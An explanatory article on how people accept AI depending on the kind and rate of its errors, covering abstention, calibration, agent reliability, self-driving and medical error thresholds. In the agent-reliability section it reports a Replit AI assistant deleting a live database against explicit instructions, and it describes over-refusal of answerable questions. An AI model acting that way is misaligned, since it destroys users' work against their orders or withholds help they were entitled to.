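# Public acceptance of AI and the kinds of error it makes

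## Error rates, kinds of error and what acceptance means

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to use AI systems or have them around. Every AI system makes some errors, and researchers in psychology, economics and computer science study how people respond to them. People may care mostly about how often a system errs, or they may care about what the errors are like. A system can sound confident or doubtful when it is wrong, it can fail on a simple sum or a hard diagnosis, and it can miss a danger or warn of one that does not exist.

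### Two systems with the same knowledge

Suppose two question-answering systems know exactly the same things, and each would get 80 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. System A answers all 100, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. System B abstains on 15, meaning it declines to answer them because it is not sure enough. It would have got 4 of those right and 11 wrong, so of the 85 questions it answers, it gets 76 right and 9 wrong.

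| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 9 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 80% | 89% |

B looks worse than A by total correct and better by the other two counts. The error rate, meaning the share of tasks or answers that a system gets wrong, does not settle which is better, because B has more than one. B is wrong on 9% of the questions and in 11% of the answers it gives, and its error rate is 24%, worse than A's, if abstentions count as failures. The choice depends on how much a user loses from a wrong answer. B gives 4 fewer right answers than A but 11 fewer wrong ones, so it is better for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than about 0.36 (4 divided by 11) of what they gain from a right one. A is therefore the better choice for a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing, and B for drug doses.

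OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Ranking the models by right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under right-or-wrong grading, a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that signals doubt. Some tests now deduct marks for wrong answers.

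One such test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model of that name got 50% of the questions right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63%. Their "hallucination rates" were 15% and 51%. These rates are easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines them as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 8 wrong answers and Astra about 19. (By the same formula, System A has a hallucination rate of 100%, since it never abstains, and System B has one of 38%.) The net scores, which are roughly right answers minus wrong ones, were nearly equal at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra, although a user would find the two systems quite different to work with. On the revised question set introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads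 on accuracy, at 79%, and on net score, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

System B probably separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than most real systems do. A system needs this ability, called discrimination, to abstain well, and calibration does not guarantee it. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.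 In the studies the paper reviewed, most values for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation at 0.71, a well-calibrated model had to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. System B withholds only 5% of its right answers, though its error rate also improves by less. If its confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, its discrimination would be about 0.89, somewhat above the range in those studies.

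### The error profile

An error profile describes how a system's errors are distributed: on which tasks, of what type, how severe, and with what stated confidence.

Stated confidence gets more attention than any other part of the profile in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. A hedge is an answer given with an expression of doubt. "Hallucination" usually means any plausible but false statement that a language model produces, but Yona and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors. System B could hedge on the 15 doubtful questions instead of declining them, which would give its user 4 more right answers and 11 wrong ones, all marked as doubtful. Such warnings help only if they are selective, because a user can't tell which answers to doubt if the system hedges on all 100 questions.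 Declining a request that the system could have answered correctly and safely is also a failure, called over-refusal, and System B does this on 4 questions.

A program that detects something can make two types of error: a miss, when it fails to flag something that is there, and a false alarm, when it flags something that is not. Suppose 1,000 people come for a scan and 10 of them have a tumour. A program that misses 2 tumours and sends 8 healthy people for further tests makes 10 errors, an error rate of 1%. A program that never flags anybody has the same error rate, because it misses all 10 tumours. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a developer has to choose a mixture of the two even when the program cannot be improved.

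Errors also differ in how difficult the failed task is, where "difficult" normally means difficult for a human. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe a "jagged frontier" in which an AI system that can summarise vast amounts of text and speak dozens of languages may miscount the letters in a common word.

Severity matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow an approach from aviation and nuclear engineering. They compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does, with low, medium and high severity weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks therefore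 has the same risk score, 0.01, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Few people would call the two agents equally acceptable, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average hides rare catastrophes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that most agent failures are benign while some are catastrophic. In one serious failure, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

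Users can often work around an error they can predict. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) tested AI systems with planted faults in a battle game. One fault made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this rule could avoid the fault by luring enemies out of that quadrant.

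Predictability also depends on whether a system behaves the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks. If System A gets the same 80 of 100 questions right on every run, it scores 1. If it has an 80% chance of getting each question right, it scores 0.36, although its average accuracy is the same. In the second case, users can't learn which questions to avoid giving it.

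The remaining dimension is visibility. Users don't think less of a system for errors they don't notice, even when those errors harm them. This puts System B at a disadvantage, because a user who checks nothing still sees its 15 abstentions but can't tell System A's 20 wrong answers from its 80 right ones. Yona and colleagues observe that checking also gets harder as AI output becomes more sophisticated, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

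### Measures of acceptance

Researchers measure acceptance in several ways, so two studies that seem to contradict each other may have used different measures. Opinion polls cover views of AI in general, or of some use of it, and include people who have never used AI. In an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Satisfaction ratings cover a single answer or conversation, and users usually give them straight away, before an error has had time to be noticed. Support for deployment is a political judgement about whether a hospital, a court or a car maker should be free to use a system, and the people making that judgement may never use the system themselves.

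Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is different from trusting the system. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, starts from the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. Experimenters rarely observe this willingness directly, so they watch whether people take advice, hand over a decision, or pay.

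People asked how much they would pay for something have reasons to name less than its full value to them. Anthis and colleagues used a standard method to address this. Each participant could earn $0.50 if an AI tool drew a diagram correctly, and first bid for the chance to use the tool. The computer then drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price, not their bid, and the others did not get to use the tool. Because the bid never sets the price, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who values it at 30 cents but bids 40 may have to pay 35, and if they bid 20 they may miss the chance to buy at 25. If a person is indifferent to risk, a bid of 25 cents implies that they believe the tool will succeed half the time.

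The same person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Reliance depends on the alternative, so someone who would get only 60 of the 100 questions right alone does well to follow System A or System B, even with a low opinion of both. People may also rely on AI for reasons other than accuracy. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which participants delegated moral decisions to an AI more often than to another human, apparently because this let them shed responsibility. Willingness to pay can change even when the product stays the same. In another experiment in the survey, listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human music until they learned where it came from, and then would pay much less for it.

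Even within a single experiment, the conclusion can depend on the measure. Anthis and colleagues showed some participants an AI tool that failed on the simplest diagrams and others a tool that failed on the most complex ones. The groups' average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. But on a questionnaire with items such as "Using AI increases my productivity", the groups differed in how much their ratings had changed since the start (p = 0.036). One secondary result with that p-value is weak evidence that difficulty has an effect, but a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have reported an effect.

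High acceptance does not show that a system deserves it, either. Irlenbusch argues that nobody can tell whether people rely on a system sensibly just from their use or acceptance of it, without evidence of how well it performs.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from a design that psychologists have long used to study human advice. A participant, the "judge", makes a decision, sees what an "advisor" recommends, and then decides again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a version in which participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction about them and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and give a new prediction and confidence rating. Comparing the two rounds shows how the advice changed participants' predictions and confidence.

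For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, the "switch fraction". For numerical estimates they compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that participants gave forecasts from what it calls enterprise AI an average weight of 0.38. At that weight, a participant who first guesses that a town has 100,000 inhabitants and then hears 200,000 from the AI settles on 138,000.

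People discount advice from humans as well as machines, so a weight of 0.38 is not enough to show distrust of machines. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises research finding that people generally stick too closely to their own first estimates. Only a comparison with a human advisor can show that people discount advice because it comes from a machine. The weight also does not measure whether the participant used the advice wisely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates overreliance, which is following undesirable or unhelpful advice, from underreliance, which is ignoring advice that would have helped. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by knowing which advice was good.

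The design suits some systems better than others. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance*, most of the AI studies that use it involve programs that pick one label from a fixed set. Chatbots, by contrast, give free-form answers. The design also requires participants to answer before they see the advice, but many people who ask a chatbot have no first answer to revise. It works poorly for System B because when the advisor abstains, participants have no answer to switch to and the weight of advice cannot be calculated.

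### Four views and where they part

There are four competing views of what drives acceptance. The simplest is that people accept AI once it errs rarely enough, whatever kind of errors it makes. Another is that they judge a system by the kind of error it makes, so that a few confident, dangerous or foolish mistakes outweigh many mild ones. A third is that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's, which would explain algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. The fourth is that errors matter little and acceptance depends mainly on other things, such as whether people distrust the institution that deploys the system or want to stay in control.

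The view that people only count errors and the view that the kind of error matters differ on three points. First, two systems that err equally often, one on easy tasks and the other on hard ones, should be equally acceptable if people only count errors, but not if the kind of error matters. Second, users' choice between System A and System B depends on whether they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. That choice can't be predicted from an error count until someone decides whether an abstention is a failure. Third, if people judge by kind, a confident error should reduce trust more than a hedged one, but only among users who notice it.

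## The view that people accept AI when it errs rarely enough

People use an AI system to get a correct translation, a correct diagnosis or a safe ride home, and a wrong result lets them down whatever form the mistake takes. The simplest view of acceptance is therefore that each use of AI has some error rate above which people will reject a system and below which they will accept it. People can also compare error rates easily. Few patients could make sense of the full error profile of a scanning program, but anyone can see that 95% accuracy is better than 90%. If this view is correct, AI companies can win acceptance by removing whichever errors are cheapest to remove, without asking which ones people hate most.

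People say that accuracy matters to them. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries, and 170 of them rated the importance of accuracy in both settings. For AI tools at work, 67% called it very or extremely important, against 33% for tools in their personal lives. This difference fits the view, since mistakes at work usually do more harm and the acceptable error rate should be lower there. But respondents can call accuracy important without acting on it, and the survey did not observe which tools anyone used.

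### Experiments that change the accuracy

Better evidence comes from three judge-advisor experiments that Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran with American crowd workers and reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). The workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, with advice from a machine-learning model.

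In the first experiment, 1,994 participants worked through 40 cases. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others got no figure. Although every group saw the same predictions, participants who had read 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or nothing. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

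Halfway through, all participants learned how many of the first 20 cases they had got right and that the model had got 80% right. After this feedback, the advertised accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from about 6%. In the second experiment, where the model turned out to be right only 55% of the time, participants who had read "90%" no longer switched significantly more often than those who had read "60%".

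The third experiment varied the model's actual record. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, depending on the group, and then all 1,042 participants saw identical predictions for the last 20. Participants switched to the model's prediction more often when its record was better, whether the advertised accuracy was 50% or 90%. An exploratory analysis of the earlier data suggests that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if it had beaten them, unless its score fell far short of the advertised accuracy.

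This is roughly how people should behave if they count errors. However, the feedback screen gave totals but never showed which predictions were wrong, so nobody could have reacted to a particularly foolish mistake. The results show that the error rate matters, which is mostly compatible with the rival views, but they leave open whether the kind of error matters as well. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is a more direct test and gives the view some support, since participants bid about the same for a tool that failed on simple diagrams as for one that failed on complex ones.

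### How low people say the error rate must be

If acceptance depends on a threshold, researchers should be able to measure it, and they have tried hardest with self-driving cars. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) infers the threshold from people's judgements of specific risks instead of asking them to name a number. One group of respondents judges risks from ordinary cars, and another judges the same risks from self-driving cars. A typical item is one death a year for every 10,000 people, which respondents can "never accept", find "hard to accept" or "easy to accept", or "fully accept". The share who accept a risk falls steadily with the logarithm of its frequency, so the researchers can fit a line for each type of car, read off the risk that, say, half of the respondents accept, and divide one figure by the other.

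In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent compared the Chinese results with a new survey in South Korea. Half of the Korean respondents accepted a yearly risk of 1 death per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but for self-driving cars half accepted a risk of only 0.22, a ratio of about 4.5. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. Respondents therefore wanted self-driving cars to be several times as safe as human drivers, with the ratio depending on the type of harm.

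American respondents also set a high threshold. In the first survey in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Much of this may come from people's opinion of their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and people who thought themselves safer drivers demanded safer cars. The simple view can explain this, because people who overrate their own driving will set too high a threshold if they compare a machine with themselves. But too high a threshold can lead to avoidable deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing the cars once they are 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

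Some self-driving cars may already be safe enough for the Chinese and Korean respondents. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the taxis and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes the taxis about 3.2 times as safe. Waymo itself counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), and 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). By those measures, the taxis are about 5.6 and 20 times as safe. The same cars would therefore pass or fail a rule that they be "four to five times as safe" depending on which crashes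 the regulator counted.

Waymo's safety advantage also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in the Institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. That makes Waymo 4.2 times as safe as human drivers in Phoenix and 1.5 times as safe in San Francisco. If people respond to error rates and know roughly what they are, they should accept Waymo more readily in Phoenix.

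Medical surveys also find high standards. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) held an informal phone poll of 45 people at a morning meeting of a Copenhagen radiology department. They asked about reports on knee osteoarthritis. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. These averages leave out one person, who would have allowed humans 30% and AI 80%. Including that person would raise them to about 11.7% and 8.4%. Even within this one department there was no single threshold, as the answers for AI had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

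A larger survey, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, asked eye, skin and radiation specialists how good an AI would have to be. For screening, 64% wanted it to perform better than the average specialist. 80% wanted the same of an AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis, even though the specialist could catch its mistakes.

In the most informative of these surveys, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) asked about misses and false alarms separately. They sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, of whom 45% and 31% replied. They described three medical tasks and how well humans perform them, and asked how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or to refer unnecessarily. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need emergency care. The nurse refers 84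 of every 100 patients who need it, and also 66 of every 100 who do not. Physicians required an AI to catch 95 of every 100 emergencies, and the public required all 100. Both groups wanted unnecessary referrals cut from 66 to 50. Answers on the other two tasks, which involved sore throats and heart attacks on an electrocardiogram, followed a similar pattern. Because so many people did not reply, the exact numbers could easily be off, but random samples are still better than the volunteers from online panels that most such surveys use.

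### Three ways to triage 1,000 patients

The Swedish answers are not the kind of threshold the simple view predicts, although they look like one. The table below shows why, using an example in which 1,000 patients have chest pain and 50 of them are emergencies. The first two rows show how the nurse and an AI that just meets the public's standard would perform. System C is an invented AI that is less likely to refer patients.

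| | Misses | Unnecessary referrals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 627 | 635 |
| AI that meets the public's standard | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| System C | 15 | 190 | 205 |

System C makes by far the fewest errors. It misjudges 20.5% of patients, while the nurse misjudges 63.5%. People would choose System C if they only counted errors. But it misses 15 emergencies, while the nurse misses 8. It also fails both the public's standard of 0 missed emergencies and the physicians' standard of 2 or 3.

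Anyone who prefers the nurse to System C accepts 437 extra unnecessary referrals to avoid 7 misses, so they must think a miss is at least 62 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. That judgement about the kind of error could be quite sensible, because a missed heart attack can kill and an unnecessary referral mostly wastes time and money. Even the ranking by total errors depends on how many patients are emergencies. If half of the 1,000 patients were emergencies, System C and the AI that meets the public's standard would make 250 errors each.

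System C's developers could probably fix the problem by lowering the risk score at which it refers a patient. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for emergencies and one for everybody else, cutting its misses to the nurse's 8 would raise its unnecessary referrals from 190 to about 340. System C would then be better than the nurse in one respect and worse in none. A company that tuned its product to minimise total errors would not choose this setting, because it would increase them by about 70%.

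A defender of the simple view could answer that people have two thresholds, one for misses and one for false alarms, and accept a system that meets both. This is a fair description of the Swedish survey, whose questions came in that form. But the view would then no longer be simple, since a company would again have to know which errors people mind.

People weigh the two types of error differently even in everyday uses. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) presented a method for measuring this. Respondents rate imaginary versions of a product that differ in how many real events they catch and in how many of their alerts are genuine. From the ratings, the researchers estimate a weight between 0 (respondents care only about catching every event) and 1 (they care only about avoiding false alerts). In the paper's invented opening example, a weight of about 0.35 for a home alarm means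 that its users care somewhat more about catching intruders than about avoiding false alerts. The survey included two alarms with the same detector, one that texts the owner when a stranger comes in and one that calls the police, because a false alert causes much more trouble when it brings the police. Yin and colleagues summarise the results as a general tendency, varying by application, to put more weight on catching events.

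The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify a number. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that no uniform number could work, because somebody must first decide which errors to count and how much each one matters. The right level also depends on how the system is used. They suggest that a program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should be better than the dermatologist, but a less accurate one may be enough if it only supplements ordinary visits to a general practitioner.

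### Whether people keep to their thresholds

A threshold in a survey is only useful to AI companies if people act on it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. When staff at the Copenhagen radiology department answered the poll, the department was already using an AI program to sort patients with knee pain. In an earlier validation study, the program's error rate was 13%, about twice what the staff said they would accept. Human readers had error rates of 10–14% on a similar task, so they would barely have met the standard for humans. The case shows that a hospital can adopt a system that its staff's stated threshold would exclude. It does not show that individuals broke their own rule, because the staff who answered may not have chosen the program, and a radiologist or trained radiographer later read every image.

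The team's reaction to the program's first mistake is also hard to explain on the simple view. The program misclassified the first patient, and the team was surprised by how sceptical this made them. With an error rate of 13%, the program had about a one in eight chance of getting that patient wrong, so a team that cared only about the rate would have learned very little from the mistake.

Road users exceed their stated limits by much more. South Korea's actual rate of road deaths was about 8 times the rate that half of Korean respondents would accept from human-driven cars, and in China it was about 90 times. Driving is still common in both countries. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need the benefits of driving. The wording of the questions probably contributed too, since the researchers counted "hard to accept" as a rejection,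 and people can find road deaths hard to accept but still drive.

Doctors do the same when they judge themselves. According to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, most Dutch general practitioners in a national survey would accept missing 0.1–1.0% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. They actually miss an estimated 0.5–5.0%.

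Meanwhile, people have started using medical AI without waiting for evidence that it meets their standards. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which 25% of British general practitioners used generative AI in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, and 17% of Americans used it for health questions at least monthly. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports that over 70% of Swedish physicians surveyed had tried chatbots, but few used them for clinical decisions. Trying a chatbot shows much weaker acceptance than letting it decide who goes to hospital, and people may well apply their strict thresholds only to such decisions.

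The simple view is still consistent with much of this evidence if people tolerate a somewhat higher error rate than they state in surveys and accept any system below it. But the road figures suggest that the limit depends on a technology's benefits and the alternatives to it, in which case the error rate alone is not enough to predict acceptance. Acceptance can also fall while AI gets more accurate. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey from such a period and found that people had become less willing to let AI make decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey asked about AI in general and respondents may not have known that error rates were falling.

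### Whether an AI can miss nothing

An AI could easily meet the Swedish public's demand for zero misses. As Rasmus Arvidsson, the survey's lead author, told the University of Gothenburg, "just make it say that everyone is sick". In the example above, that would mean 950 unnecessary referrals. But the public also asked for no more than 475, and meeting both demands at once is difficult.

The difficulty depends on discrimination, which here means the ability to give emergencies higher risk scores than other patients. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the nurse's results correspond to a discrimination of about 0.66 and System C's to 0.83. The physicians' standard of catching 95% of emergencies while sending half of the other patients home requires about 0.88. Catching 99.9% while still sending half of the others home requires almost 0.99. Catching all of them is impossible under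 this assumption, because the two curves overlap everywhere and a few emergencies will always score as low as indigestion.

Real programs don't reach zero errors either. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a program on real cases that earlier triage had got wrong, and rated its safety at 94%. These cases were unusually hard, so the program would presumably do better with ordinary patients, but some would still be harmed.

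Nobody could verify a claim of zero misses. If an AI catches all 50 emergencies among the 1,000 patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 emergencies in a row without a miss, which would take about 60,000 patients with chest pain. A good system could meet the physicians' limit of 5%, and a hospital could check that it did. A developer who wants to satisfy the public has to pick some miss rate above zero, but the survey doesn't show what rate people would accept if they knew how many unnecessary referrals each further reduction would cause.

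## The view that people judge AI by the kind of error it makes

People who would accept hundreds of unnecessary referrals to avoid a few missed emergencies are judging errors by the harm they do. But the kind of error can matter even when the harm is equal, because an error is also evidence about what else a system will get wrong. A client whose accountant overlooks an obscure tax rule has little reason to worry about the rest of the accounts, but one whose accountant adds up a column of figures wrongly should recheck every page, even if both mistakes cost the same £50.

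This kind of inference works for people because human misunderstandings follow patterns. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven). All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to see only one or two. Exams can test a whole subject with a few questions for the same reason. If users reason about AI like this, they can form very different expectations of two systems with the same error rate.

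### What a single error reveals

Suppose a user thinks that a new AI tool is equally likely to be one of two types. A "human-like" tool gets 95% of easy tasks right and 60% of hard ones. An "erratic" tool gets 75% right on both. After seeing the tool fail once, the user should apply Bayes' rule and multiply the odds that it is erratic by the ratio of an erratic tool's chance of failing that task to a human-like tool's chance. For an easy task, the ratio is 25% to 5%, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1. For a hard task, it is 25% to 40%, so the odds fall to 0.625:1. The table shows what the user should then expect.

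| | Chance that the tool is erratic | Expected accuracy, easy tasks | Expected accuracy, hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any error | 50% | 85% | 68% | 76% |
| After an easy-task error | 83% | 78% | 73% | 75% |
| After a hard-task error | 38% | 87% | 66% | 77% |

The hard-task error slightly raises the expected accuracy on easy tasks, because it makes the human-like type more likely. The averages barely differ, so a user who must give the tool all tasks or none should hardly care which error they saw.

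A user who can choose which tasks to give a tool should care which kind of error it makes, but the effect on total use could go either way. Someone who needs at least 80% accuracy would stop using the tool after an error on an easy task, but would keep using it for easy tasks after an error on a hard one. Someone who needs only 70% would use it for both kinds of task after an error on an easy task, but only for easy tasks after an error on a hard one. The view therefore predicts a change in which tasks people use a tool for more clearly than it predicts a drop in total use. Before their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues made the related prediction that errors on easy tasks would surprise users more and leave them less certain about the tool.

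Total use is more likely to fall when users are unsure how able the tool is than when they are unsure which type it is. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, assume that people judge an AI as having a single level of ability, as examiners do with pupils. Failing an easy task is then stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. For example, if the alternative to the human-like tool is a weak one that gets 75% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks right, an easy-task error lowers the average expected accuracy from 65% to 57%, while a hard-task error lowers it only to 62%. This way of thinking also leads users to divide work badly. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, users who see AI beat humans at one task conclude that it must be better at the other too. They therefore never settle on giving AI only one of the two tasks, even when that would be the most profitable choice.

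Real users probably react less than these calculations suggest. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants revised their estimates of its accuracy only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. At that rate, an error on an easy task would lower the expected accuracy on easy tasks from 85% to about 82% instead of 78%. Participants also carried their estimates over to unrelated tasks. If they finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's true accuracy was different for each task.

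### How people generalise from an AI's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude from an AI's successes and failures, a pattern they call the "human generalization function". Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects ranging from law to mathematics.

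Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would. The program predicted that people have a 46% chance of changing their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The survey answers showed a similar pattern. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour is unlikely to change what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to. This fits the idea that failures on easy tasks are especially informative, though the researchers warn that the pattern does not hold for every pair.

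These generalisations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic and gives it nothing else. The user then sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus and trusts it with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gives 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

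To see whether this happened with real systems, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, all now obsolete, and scored how well people's predicted expectations matched what each model could do. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest (0.569) for users willing to rely on an answer they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but lowest (0.379) for users who wanted to be 99% sure. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

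The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and each was estimated from only 500 pairs of questions. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. It is also a fraction of the best score each model could have had, so making fewer errors did not in itself raise GPT-4's score. The researchers also did not observe anyone choosing tasks for these models. The result suggests that people could foresee GPT-4's failures no better than a weak model's, but GPT-4 could still have done less harm in total.

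People also expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed how many questions another person or an AI had got right. The researchers had matched the AI systems to the humans in accuracy on each topic, but participants expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even after repeatedly seeing the true scores. When a weak AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four topics, even though they had been underestimating it on mathematics and video games.

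This does not necessarily contradict the finding that most answers have no effect on people's expectations about other questions, because Vafa and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time, while those in the trivia experiment saw scores on whole sets. One wrong answer about a television comedy is poor evidence about arithmetic, but a low score on several subjects is better evidence of general weakness. Participants in the trivia experiment still read too much into low scores.

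### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

Well before chatbots, researchers had noticed that people judge dangerous technologies by more than the number of deaths. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of activities such as driving and flying, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed the data and found the numbers fragile. Starr had only four involuntary risks, and had assigned an arbitrary benefit to one of them, natural hazards. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but their alternative method gave about $100. They called any numerical ratio speculative, though they agreed that personal control seems to matter for acceptance.

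Psychologists took a more direct approach, known as psychometric research, and asked people to rate how risky various activities and technologies are. Respondents also rated qualities such as dread, familiarity and control over exposure. Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987). Hazards that people dread, do not understand or cannot control seem riskier to them than the expected number of deaths would suggest. Nuclear power was the standard example. These ratings measure perceived risk, not whether people use a technology, and a correlation across hazards cannot prove that dread causes a high rating.

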